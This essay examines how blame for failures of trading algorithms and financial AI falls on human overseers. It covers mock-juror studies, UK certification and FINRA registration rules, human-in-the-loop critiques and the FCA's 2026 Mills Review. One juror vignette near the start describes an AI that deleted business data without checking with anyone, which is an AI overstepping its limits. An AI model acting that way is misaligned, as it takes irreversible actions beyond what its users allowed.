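Courts and regulators cannot fine an algorithm, so any blame people would give the machine has to go to someone else or disappear. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where that blame goes and connected the question to Elish's moral crumple zone. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. They then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

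In the first round, 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65 per cent because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first." Three others happened to start from identical figures in a case about a leaked manuscript, but they moved the AI's 15 per cent in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
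| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B divided it among the others in proportion to their existing shares. Juror C moved the AI's whole share, and part of the company's, onto the victim and the user.

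Nguyen and colleagues use the term "leakage" for cases where the AI's blame reaches the victim or the user instead of the company. By their broadest measure, this happened in 73 per cent of the responses that had blamed the AI, but that includes people like Juror B, who kept the balance between the human parties and the company unchanged. Only 27 per cent of the responses went beyond proportional scaling, as Juror C's did, and some of those shifted blame only to the victim. The user took a disproportionate share in 16 of 95 responses (17 per cent).

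The effect exists, but most jurors did not hold the user disproportionately responsible for what the machine did. The users in these cases had given an AI system instructions, but they were not employed to supervise one. Jurors might have more sympathy for an employee because the employer chose the system, or less because supervising it was the employee's job.

### From mock jurors to regulators and employers

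These findings apply most directly to people who resemble the participants, such as jurors and newspaper readers. But Awad and Levine warn that even these people may respond differently to news of a real accident, because it comes with emotional details and other people's opinions.

Unlike participants in these experiments, regulators can demand logs and spend months establishing what was on the screen and how long the overseer had. In the hospital experiment, learning about bad design did not reduce the blame people placed on the nurse, whereas the FCA criticised the design of Citigroup's warning box. Many of the regulators' rules also bind only firms, so an experiment in which people blame the human 17 points more than the machine is weak evidence of whom a regulator will fine.

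Employers have the logs too, but they also have an interest in who is blamed. The manager who judges a trader may have chosen the limits that failed, and none of these experiments gave the person assigning blame a similar reason to protect themselves. *Hiding Behind Machines* warns that companies could take advantage of people's leniency by shifting responsibility to algorithms. Citigroup instead publicly blamed an individual's error, perhaps because blaming its software would have drawn attention to its controls.

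An experiment with real money at stake shows that traders have their own interest in where blame falls. Kovalchuk's *Responsibility, Algorithmic Influence, and Regret in Financial Human‑Algorithm Collaboration* reports that 88 people made 1,320 decisions in a trading simulator with help from an algorithm. They took much of the responsibility for gains but far less for losses, and after a loss they thought the algorithm had influenced them more. The people in the lending experiments, who only imagined a mistake, accepted extra responsibility when their partner was an AI. People may not do the same after an actual loss, so an employer has reason to check a trader's account against the order log.

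No experiment appears to have asked financial regulators or trading managers to judge an overseer. The closest is in medicine, where Tacconelli and colleagues examined whether the jurors' pattern extends to legal systems in which court-appointed experts decide liability. A trading version could give compliance officers the same order log and vary only how long the overseer had to cancel. It could also borrow from *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), which let investors reward or penalise an agent for a risky decision and varied whether the investors knew the outcome. If officers who did not know the size of the loss were much more forgiving, that would suggest officers were punishing the overseer for the loss rather than for the overseer's conduct.

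## British and American rules that name the people responsible for a trading algorithm

British and American regulators have tried to decide in advance who is responsible for a trading algorithm. In Britain, staff who approve algorithms or manage the checks on them need a yearly certificate from their firm, and senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules. In the United States, the people who lead the design of trading algorithms at brokers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the SEC's supervision.

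These rules could make a moral crumple zone less likely, because they record who approved a bad setting as well as which trader encountered it. They could also create one if the named person is responsible but lacks the necessary information or time, the authority to refuse, or any influence over the design. No regulator appears to have published a penalty against an individual under these rules for an algorithm's failure, so most of the evidence comes from the rules' wording, consultations and what the FCA has found inside firms.

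### The certificate for algorithmic trading

The British rules are part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 and reached most financial firms by 2019. The FCA's *The Certification Regime* explains that regulators approve senior managers individually, while firms vet the certified staff below them. A firm must take reasonable care that nobody does a certified job without a valid certificate, which states that the firm considers the person fit and proper for it. A certificate lasts for at most 12 months under the FCA handbook chapter *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime*.

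The algorithmic trading function is one of the eight kinds of certified job. The FCA defines it to cover anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm or of a change to one. It also covers anyone who decides whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, and anyone with significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of that compliance. Those obligations include the exchanges' rules as well as the regulator's.

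The definition of deployment is broad. It applies to purchased algorithms, and it includes moving an existing algorithm to a new exchange or leaving an idle one in place if it can generate orders. Knight Capital's Power Peg, which sat unused on the firm's servers for nine years, would probably have met that test, and a British firm in the same position would have needed a certified person to decide whether the old code still complied with the rules.

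The definition leaves out many of the people closest to the orders, including traders who only enter orders into an algorithm and staff who watch alerts without managing the monitoring. FX Markets' *FCA expands accountability to HFT traders* described the new rules as a measure for algorithmic and high-frequency traders, so readers could easily miss these exclusions. A trader may still need a certificate under a different heading, which covers people who trade the firm's own money and could significantly harm the firm. Citigroup's trader probably came under that heading.

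A stand-in can do a certified job without a certificate for less than four weeks, but only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the absence. Citigroup's usual monitoring team was away on 2 May 2022 for scheduled leave, and that would not qualify. The exception would in any case matter only for whoever managed the monitoring. The desk that took over that morning could have been fully compliant and still have monitored the wrong things.

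### Who counts as the approver

Several people often sign off the same change to an algorithm, so the FCA has published guidance on whose approval counts. Suppose a firm wants to raise an algorithm's selling limit from 10 to 20 per cent of a share's trading volume. The head of the desk approves the change and passes it to the head of electronic trading, who is more senior. A compliance officer may also check it against the exchange's rules.

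| What the firm's staff sign | Who gives the approval |
|---|---|
| Both heads approve the new percentage, and the firm's procedures require the senior one to review the decision in detail | The head of electronic trading |
| Both heads approve the new percentage, but the procedures do not require a detailed review | Both heads |
| The desk head approves the new percentage, and the compliance officer approves its compliance with exchange rules | The desk head and the compliance officer |

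The guidance makes it hard for a senior person to sign without checking and leave a junior as the only approver. If the firm's procedures require a detailed review, the head of electronic trading is the approver, even if they signed without reading anything. If the procedures don't require one, both the head of electronic trading and the desk head count as approvers, which is fair to the extent that the desk head did the checking.

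But the guidance depends on what the procedures require, and a firm can require a detailed review without allowing time for one. A head of electronic trading who had to review thirty changes a week would be the sole approver of changes they had barely looked at. The definition sets no minimum review time and gives the approver no right to see particular test results.

The guidance also determines only who needs a certificate. The regulators' Conduct Rules, which set basic standards of behaviour, apply to most employees, certified or not. The desk head could therefore face discipline for a careless check, even if only the senior colleague counts as the approver.

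### The duty to authorise each algorithm

A separate technical standard, which Britain inherited from the European Union, forbids a firm to deploy an algorithm, or a substantial update to one, until a designated person has authorised it. Under its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, senior management must choose this person, who need not be a senior manager.

The authoriser should have a good deal of information on which to base the decision. The firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading and make sure it does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off by staff if necessary. Before deployment, the firm must also set limits on measures such as the price, value and number of orders. Its written methods must allocate responsibilities and sufficient resources, and explain how staff can seek instructions.

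For every material change to the software, the firm must be able to establish what the change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Such a record would have included details missing from the published accounts of earlier failures, such as who approved Everbright's order system after so little testing. The firm does not have to record what the approver saw before signing, how long they had or what they asked for and were refused, so after a failure an investigator can identify the approver more easily than any circumstances that might excuse them.

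The authoriser has the power to refuse, because the algorithm cannot lawfully go live without their approval. How freely they can use that power depends on how the firm treats someone who delays a profitable strategy, and the standard gives them no special protection. They also have limited influence over the design, because they make their decision after the developers have done most of their work. Nor can they catch a mistake made later, during installation. Someone could have properly authorised Knight's new code on the basis of good tests, and the technician could still have missed the eighth server.

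The authoriser's position is even weaker in international firms because the developers may be abroad. The certification function generally covers only work done from a British office, and the FCA found in 2025 that many trading firms developed algorithms globally but put them through a local approval process in Britain. That approval achieves little unless the local approver can reject what colleagues abroad have built.

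### The senior manager's duty

Senior managers have the most control over budgets, staffing and priorities, and usually the least knowledge of any particular algorithm. A Conduct Rule requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for complies with regulatory requirements. Under a related duty in the Financial Services and Markets Act, regulators can penalise a senior manager when the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area.

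The regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A 2013 act required managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament shifted the burden of proof to the regulator in 2016.

This duty fits the idea of control better than the other British rules do, because it depends on what a person in that position could have done. A manager who had asked for a limit on the total value of a basket, but whose board had refused to pay for it, would have a good defence, while one who had never asked whether London had the same limit as New York would have a weaker one. Judgements of what was reasonable are still open to the hindsight that John Allspaw complained of in the Knight case.

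Firms can also leave a responsibility unassigned, in which case it falls to the chief executive by default, according to guidance reproduced in the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). One purpose of the rules, however, is to make firms allocate responsibilities deliberately. A chief executive has the authority to fix almost anything but may not know that a control exists. Similarly, Knight's chief executive did not know about the router's weaknesses when he signed the firm's yearly certification under the American Market Access Rule.

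Employees who temporarily cover for a senior manager are more exposed. Since April 2026, they have been subject to the conduct rules for senior managers, including the duty to take reasonable steps. If the firm applies for approval of a candidate within 12 weeks, the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. Someone who takes over a trading business for a few months has the duty immediately but can do little about limits and systems that others chose years earlier. The reasonableness test should protect them, because less can be expected of someone who has been in the job for only a few months.

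The 2026 changes also added guidance that a senior manager can break the rule by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that staff and contractors report certain problems, so that the firm can disclose them promptly to the FCA. This gives managers a reason to make it easy for developers to report bad news. At Two Sigma, employees did warn senior management about the unlocked models, but the firm took years to act.

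### What the FCA found in 2025

In a review published in August 2025, the FCA assessed how ten principal trading firms applied the technical standard. Most had documented procedures that made clear who was accountable for developing, testing and deploying an algorithm. Some had a senior manager approve every change, however small. In some firms, compliance staff questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market. These firms also started new algorithms with small pilot trades that staff examined closely, giving approvers more information and more time.

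Other firms gave their named staff much less. Some compliance teams knew too little about algorithms to challenge how the firm traded. Some firms had no formal deployment procedures, and often nobody was clearly responsible for important steps. Some boards received no information about deployments. Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the product, so their approvers would be vouching for a system that nobody at the firm could fully explain.

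The FCA responded mildly. It gave all ten firms individual feedback and asked some for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm has done or will do something. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, reports that two firms gave attestations. The FCA had made no further data requests since finishing the review. It had concluded that most of the firms understood their obligations well, so its mild response does not mean it was ignoring serious breaches. But the response did little to show what happens to a named person who neglects the job.

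### The plan to take certification out of statute

The April 2026 reforms made certification easier without changing who needs a certificate for algorithmic trading. A firm can now issue the certificate by email and renew it as part of a yearly appraisal. The FCA expects renewals to be less detailed than first assessments. From 10 July 2026, it also stopped requiring several overlapping certificates for the same person, which it estimated would cut the number of certified roles by about 15 per cent. For example, the head of a trading desk who approves algorithms and manages other certified staff no longer needs separate certification as a manager.

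The UK Treasury wants to go further, and announced in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) that it would remove the certification regime from the Financial Services and Markets Act, including the requirement to renew certificates every year. Regulators could then write their own, more flexible rules for staff below senior managers. The government and the regulators aim to halve the burden of the whole regime.

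The government had received 58 responses to its consultation, mostly from firms and trade associations. A significant majority favoured removal. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of yearly assessments that took up managers' time with little benefit, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought certification reinforced accountability below senior managers, and some feared standards would diverge, particularly at smaller firms.

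The majority had an obvious interest in lower costs, but their complaint still matters for approvers. If the yearly assessment is a formality, it does not test whether compliance officers understand the algorithms they sign off, and they can hold the title without that understanding. Abolishing the assessment would not give them that understanding either. A shorter, harder assessment for the few people who approve algorithms would do more good than a routine one for thousands of staff.

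Removal needs an act of Parliament, and the government has promised to time it to avoid a gap before any replacement rules. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) had passed the House of Lords and reached the committee stage in the Commons by 27 November 2026. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*, a consultancy's guide to the reforms, links the legislation to the plan to halve the burden. In October, the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) announced proposals for regulators to carry out enhanced checks on significantly fewer roles.

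### FINRA's registration of developers

The American rule applies earlier, to the people who design the algorithm. FINRA sought comment on the idea in *Registration of Associated Persons Who Develop Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2015). The SEC approved the final version in April 2016, and it has been in force since January 2017. Anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy must register as a securities trader, and so must anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day. They must pass the same exam as traders and complete the same continuing education.

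The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2016) explains FINRA's reasoning. Traders already had to register, but the developers who wrote their algorithms often did not, and could claim that nobody required them to know the firm's legal obligations. FINRA wanted at least one person who understood both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the algorithm would comply with the rules. Several British compliance officers told interviewers they lacked this combination of knowledge.

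Suppose a head trader describes a strategy to a lead developer, whose team of five then writes the program. The head trader and the lead developer must both register. A junior developer must register only if he or she is primarily responsible for the work or supervises others day to day. If one person designs the strategy, writes the code and directs later changes, only that person has to register. A committee can approve a design without all its members registering, as long as the firm names one registered person as primarily responsible for what the strategy should do.

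A modification is normally "significant" if it changes code in a way that affects how the strategy works. Replacing the index that an algorithm follows would qualify, but changing the supplier of market data generally would not. This definition may be poorly suited to preventing failures. Missing market data disabled two of the figures that could have alerted Citigroup's trader, and at Jane Street, a change to an exchange's data contributed to the firm trading on old prices.

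Lead developers have more influence over design than anyone the British certificate covers, and they usually work over weeks or months rather than seconds. But registration does not give them the authority to stop a launch if the head trader insists on going ahead. A trading exam would not have solved Knight's main problem either. A developer who knew the Market Access Rule might have asked why the router had no limit behind it, but knowing securities law would not have revealed that one server still held the old code.

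A firm may assign a lead developer to a registered supervisor on the trading side, outside the developer's usual chain of command. The developer's own boss then does not have to register if that boss is not involved from day to day, but the registered supervisor may have to answer for code written by someone whose deadlines, pay and priorities another manager sets.

### Objections to the American rule

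Six organisations and individuals commented on FINRA's first proposal. Susquehanna International Group, a large trading firm, objected most strongly. It argued that registration would drive good developers away from brokers, leaving less qualified people to build the algorithms and making markets less stable. It thought robust system controls would prevent more harm than registration, and suggested training technology staff or having registered colleagues chaperone them instead of making them register.

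FINRA agreed that controls were critical but replied that education was a separate need, because an algorithm can work perfectly and still break the law, for instance by placing orders that nobody intends to trade on. This argument is good for market abuse but weaker for accidents, where the controls that Susquehanna favoured would usually help more. FINRA also pointed out that it had limited the rule to people primarily responsible for the work rather than whole departments.

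The principal traders' group of the trade association FIA supported the overall aim but disagreed about the scope (FIA PTG, 2015). It wanted to include people who develop partly automated tools, which it thought could cause the same problems, and to exempt job categories such as researchers and hardware technicians. FINRA decided to begin with automated systems that generate or route orders, and refused to exempt anyone by job title, because what a person does to an algorithm matters more than their title. FINRA accepted a narrower request from the stock exchange operator IEX and changed the rule's wording to cover only "day-to-day" supervisors.

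Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, suggested concentrating on the firms that could affect the market most, rather than on individuals, and giving new rules an expiry date because technology changes quickly. FINRA rejected both ideas, saying that everyone in a registered category should be qualified and that it already updated its exams regularly. But FINRA could update an exam without checking whether it was worth having, and an expiry date would have forced it to check.

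That question is still hard to answer, because FINRA asked firms how many people the rule would affect and what it would cost, but received no figures. It had observed algorithms that led to manipulative trading and possible legal violations, but gave no count of cases caused by a developer's ignorance of the rules. The SEC received one comment letter on the final version, from an association of registration managers. According to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2016), the association supported the rule and asked for a clearer definition and enough time to identify the staff concerned.

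### Whom the rules would have named

Applying both sets of rules to people in earlier incidents gives a better idea of where each set places responsibility. The comparison is hypothetical because some of these people worked in the other country or before the rules existed.

| Person | British algorithmic trading certificate | FINRA's developer registration |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup's trader, who confirmed the mistaken basket | No, but probably certified as a trader | No, but traders had to register already |
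| Whoever approved loosening Citigroup's price control | Yes, if the control was part of the algorithm | Unclear, because it may have been a setting rather than code |
| Knight's technician, who missed a server | No | No |
| The lead developer of Knight's new router code | Only if they also approved it for use | Yes |
| Goldman's employee, who lifted the circuit breakers | Only if they managed the monitoring | No, though an older rule covered staff who monitor algorithms |

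Neither rule would have named Knight's technician. FINRA expressly excluded staff who integrate an algorithm into a firm's systems, and the British function covers the person who approves a change, not the one who installs it. The rules therefore mostly name people with more control than those nearest to the failure, whereas in a moral crumple zone the blame falls on someone who had little control.

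Responsibility for Citigroup's missing limit on the total value of a basket is harder to assign. Nobody had to approve leaving the limit out, so no signature would have identified the person responsible. Someone who had to decide whether the London system complied with the firm's obligations might have noticed the gap, but only if that job covered the order management system as well as the algorithm. A senior manager's duty to take reasonable steps covers omissions more naturally than a rule about approvals does.

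### Better care, or someone to blame

People named as responsible for an algorithm have a reason to ask questions before it goes live, and a firm that has to name someone may discover that nobody was in charge. The National Law Review reported that FINRA wanted staff to be "trained, educated and accountable" for their part in algorithmic trading. The FCA's two reviews of algorithmic trading offer some support for this approach. In 2025 it found that firms' assessments of their own compliance had improved since its 2018 review and that their governance had matured. Certification began to apply to these firms between the two reviews, but it may have contributed little, because the technical standard also took effect in 2018 and the FCA was pressing firms to improve throughout.

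Citigroup's crash is evidence against the regime's effectiveness. It happened six years after the regime began for banks, and the missing limit had gone uncorrected that whole time even though the firm's senior managers already had named responsibilities. The crash shows that a firm can neglect a control for years under the regime, but it does not show that the regime has no effect, since nobody knows how many other failures it prevented.

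Approvers who lack technical knowledge face the greatest risk of unfair blame. The public might judge a compliance officer who approves an algorithm as harshly as participants in the hospital experiments judged the nurse, even after learning that others had designed the system badly. The firm may have no record of the decision not to hire someone who could read the code.

Naming people is therefore most likely to make them more careful when they understand the algorithm and can refuse to approve it without harming their careers. FINRA's rule favours understanding because it starts with the lead developer. The British authorisation duty better supports refusal because the firm needs the approval before it can trade. Neither country requires firms to name someone who has both the understanding and the freedom to refuse. A firm could come close by having a developer from another team review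 the code and recording the evidence that developer saw and any objections they raised.

### Penalties so far

Regulators have published no penalties against individuals, so it is hard to argue that they use these rules to find scapegoats. In the Citigroup case, the FCA and the PRA fined the firm, although they could have pursued a senior manager if they had evidence of a personal failure. It is easier to prove that a firm lacked a control than that a particular manager should have noticed it was missing.

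The closest British precedent comes from ordinary banking. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage a supplier before a disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. He was a senior executive with a large say in the project, not a technician, so the case suggests that the duty can extend to people who control a technical project that fails. It also shows that regulators can prove or settle such a case when they have enough evidence.

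Named staff can suffer even if no regulator acts, because their employer judges whether they remain fit and proper. A trading firm that blames an approver for a failure can decline to renew the approver's certificate, and the approver then cannot do the job there. A new employer considering them for another certified job must ask for a reference covering the previous six years. Under the April 2026 guidance, when an employee leaves before an investigation ends, the old firm should consider mentioning suspected misconduct if it has good grounds, but should not pass on unproven allegations or mere suspicions.

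These safeguards matter because the managers responsible for the reference may have their own reasons to blame the approver. In the United States, a broker must tell FINRA why a registered employee left, so a developer's next employer can also see the old employer's account of events in the developer's registration record.

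## Rules that put a human in the loop of financial AI

Certification and developer registration cover people who build a trading algorithm or approve it before it trades. Regulators are now working out how staff should supervise AI agents, which break a goal into tasks and carry them out with little help. The usual proposal is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's actions, watch them or be able to stop them.

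Some legal scholars think people are bad at the kind of oversight these rules require. If they are right, a rule meant to keep people in control could create moral crumple zones. The person supervising the system would have the formal power to stop it but little chance of knowing when to do so, and could still take the blame when it fails.

### The case against relying on an overseer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Others require that staff be free to depart from the machine's advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, for example by an overseer who understands the system and has the authority to change its decisions.

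An agency can evade a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the system proposes. Letting staff overrule the system helps only if they do so when it is wrong. Meaningful human involvement would be better, but Green found little evidence that people can provide it.

Green relied largely on research into automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed that research in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Green had also run experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen in which people used an algorithm's predictions to judge loan applicants and criminal defendants. The participants could not tell how accurate the algorithm was and did not rely on it more when it performed better.

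Some evidence suggests that people can catch an algorithm's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect used a computer-generated risk score, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The staff could notice when a score did not fit because they had other information about each family, whereas an overseer who sees only the machine's output has nothing to compare it with.

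Green also argued that an ineffective overseer makes a flawed system easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though its vendor kept the method secret. The court relied partly on the judges' freedom to disagree with the score. If judges rarely know when to disagree, that freedom protects defendants much less than the court assumed. Green argued that oversight policies create a false sense of security in this way and help agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

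He proposes requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. Trading firms have no comparable public process, but a regulator could ask them for the same evidence.

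Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, American law professors, were less inclined to give up on human overseers. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they criticised lawmakers for adding a person to compensate for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. They called this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A person and a machine can do worse together than either would alone, for instance if the person stops paying attention and then suddenly has to take over.

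"Humans in the Loop" (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a human in the loop might play, and several of them apply to a trading desk. A person might be there to correct mistakes, to shut the system down in an emergency, to slow it down, or to be answerable when something goes wrong. An employee who clicks "approve" without reading slows the system slightly and can be blamed afterwards, but corrects nothing. A rule that requires only "human review" lets the firm choose which of these roles the reviewer fills.

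Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to state what role the human should play and then regulate the whole arrangement so that a person can perform it. They drew on older American rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Nuclear regulators, for example, license reactor operators and also review the design of control rooms. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed open, but its light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent a signal to close it. A review of that design would have helped the operators more than a stricter duty to be careful.

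### Redress and deterrence

The usual reply to these critics is that somebody has to be held responsible for an automated decision. People who lose money need someone to claim it from, and the threat of a penalty can make a person, but not a program, more careful.

Redress matters to customers. In a survey that the FCA commissioned in 2026, 67 per cent of respondents worried about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. A rule that makes the firm liable is enough to provide redress without an overseer, if the firm can afford to pay. Two Sigma repaid its clients $165 million from its own money, more than any employee could have paid.

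Deterrence is a better argument for naming individuals. Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI for the FCA, argued that personal accountability could restrain firms that would otherwise pursue "growth at all costs" and accept regulatory sanctions as a "priced risk". Trading firms could accept that risk because a faster system earns money every day, while a serious failure may occur once in ten years.

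However, the argument supports punishing whoever can change the system. A senior manager who fears a penalty can hire more reviewers, lower the limits or cancel the project. An employee who approves queued trades can only work more slowly or reject more trades, and the firm may object to both. Fear of dismissal may make that employee more attentive, but this doesn't help if the employee lacks the time or information to check the trades.

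The person who corrects an AI system's mistakes need not be the person who answers for the system. British regulators have come close to separating the two roles, since the duty to take reasonable steps falls on senior managers. In 2026, the main question about individual responsibility in Britain was what that duty requires of a manager whose firm uses autonomous AI.

### Britain's search for guidance

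The FCA began 2026 opposed to special rules for AI. It had told Parliament's Treasury Committee that its existing rules, including the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, were enough, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. But in January the committee's report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers for harm caused through AI.

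"Assurance" means evidence that a system works as intended, such as test results or an independent review. The committee's request was sensible because the reasonable-steps duty doesn't specify how much assurance a manager needs. A manager might read a summary, commission an outside test or insist on understanding the model personally, and find out only after a failure whether that was enough.

Firms also wanted help, but disagreed about its form. TheCityUK, an industry body, reported in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that some of its members would welcome non-binding illustrative scenarios. Others wanted any clarification to address clearly defined problems backed by evidence.

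#### The Mills Review

Mills published his findings in July 2026. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA had commissioned, deals with retail finance, such as savings, loans and insurance for the public, so it is not guidance for trading desks. Its account of how people's jobs change as AI becomes more autonomous applies to them anyway. Mills described five roles, which Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* summarises. The trading examples in this table are invented:

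| The human's role | What the AI does | Example from a trading desk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | A trader asks for a summary of the news |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | A trader and an AI system put together a basket of shares |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the human decides | The system suggests a trade, which the trader enters |
| Approver | Prepares or starts an action, which the human authorises | The system fills in the order and waits for a click |
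| Observer | Acts within agreed limits while the human monitors outcomes | The system trades while staff watch for alerts |

According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), Mills thought the senior managers' regime still worked well when staff acted as operators, collaborators or consultants. He expected it to become harder to show who was accountable as staff moved towards approving and observing. No respondent to the review asked for the accountability model itself to change.

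Trading firms have long had the last two roles, approver and observer. Citigroup's trader was in effect an approver when the confirmation box appeared, and its monitoring staff were observers. In 2022 the trader approved the mistaken sale and the observers did not report the alerts, which supports Mills's concern. The case also shows that the difficulty can arise without advanced AI, because Citigroup's algorithm was splitting orders in a conventional way.

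A trader who moves from consultant to approver still makes the final decision but no longer enters the suggested order. Typing the quantity gives a trader a chance to notice that it is absurd. When everything is already filled in, agreeing takes less effort than objecting.

Mills wrote that firms and individuals "remain accountable for outcomes", even where parts of a model's behaviour, performance and changes are outside their direct control. Read on its own, this comes close to describing a moral crumple zone. That standard is fair to a firm, which can decline to use a model it cannot control. It is also fair to a senior manager who chose the model, but much less fair to a junior employee whom that manager told to approve the model's decisions.

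Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps and how firms exercise accountability across connected systems. The law firm CMS's article *The Mills Review* says it remains an open question how the duty to take reasonable steps applies. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) adds that greater autonomy and opacity may make it difficult to identify who is responsible and to maintain meaningful human control.

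Other parts of the review explain why approving individual actions is a weak safeguard. Models can drift, becoming less reliable over time, and can produce plausible but wrong answers. Someone who approves one trade at a time cannot easily notice drift, because each trade may look reasonable while the average result gets worse. Detecting drift requires comparing thousands of trades. The law firm HSF Kramer reads the review as calling for continuous monitoring of outcomes and clear ways to escalate problems, in addition to checks before deployment.

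Mills also warned that firms relying on similar models may all act the same way at once. During the flash crash of 2010, many firms' systems stopped trading at the same time, though each decision was prudent on its own. An approver at one firm cannot see what other firms' agents are about to do, so only an exchange or a regulator can see enough of the market to catch the problem.

Mills expected firms to allow more automation for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls to large or important actions. Firms would have to decide whether a person approves an action in advance, supervises it as it happens or reviews only the exceptions. For agents that act for consumers, he described limited authority that the customer grants in advance and can withdraw. A trading firm could similarly give an agent a hard limit on its total position, which would restrain the agent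 even when it trades too fast for a person to approve each order.

According to A&O Shearman's account of the review, a firm that cannot tell who would pay for a loss caused by another company's agent will probably demand human confirmation at every step. This confirmation is meant to settle who pays and may do nothing to detect mistakes. Crootof and her colleagues would classify it as an accountability role. If the firm then treats the confirmation as proof that someone checked the action, it has created the false sense of security that Green described.

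Mills applied his own scale to the FCA, recommending that it use AI in its supervision up to the level at which officials approve the AI's actions, but not the level at which they only observe. That limit is cautious, and officials may have days to review each enforcement decision, but someone in the same role on a trading desk could have only seconds.

He also proposed that the FCA build its own capability to evaluate AI models, so that it would not depend only on firms' and suppliers' assessments. This recommendation is the closest to Green's institutional oversight, because the FCA would test a system before anyone relied on an overseer to catch its errors.

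#### October's examples and November's statement

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from its supervision of firms, its discussions with the industry and its AI testing schemes for firms. The three main subjects are the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins reproduced in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules, so those rules still determine who is responsible.

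David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, criticised the findings for doing little to clarify what the regulator expects. Investment Week reported his criticism in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), under a headline about an accountability gap among senior managers.

Rundle's criticism has force because the committee had asked what level of assurance the FCA expected, and examples of good practice do not specify one. An example shows what a well-run firm did, but a manager who did less cannot tell from it whether they broke a rule. A manager who copied the example cannot be sure they did enough either, since a different model may need different checks.

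The FCA's approach can still be defended. A fixed standard, such as one outside test a year, would go out of date and might become a formality, as several firms said the yearly certificate had. Lawyers who advise firms also have reason to want certainty, because it makes their clients easier to defend. The FCA could partly satisfy Rundle by publishing a few worked cases that state whether the manager took reasonable steps.

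The need for such cases will grow if penalties follow. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expect action over weaknesses the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. If the first detailed account of reasonable steps comes in an enforcement notice, the manager concerned will learn the standard too late. John Allspaw's warning about outcome bias would then apply, because the regulator would be defining adequate care in a case it already knew had gone badly.

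On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for those who want to develop and deploy AI agents in financial services. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This audience is wider than the one the senior managers' regime covers, and includes companies that design the agents. A supplier that decides what an approval screen displays can have more control over a mistake than the employee who reads that screen.

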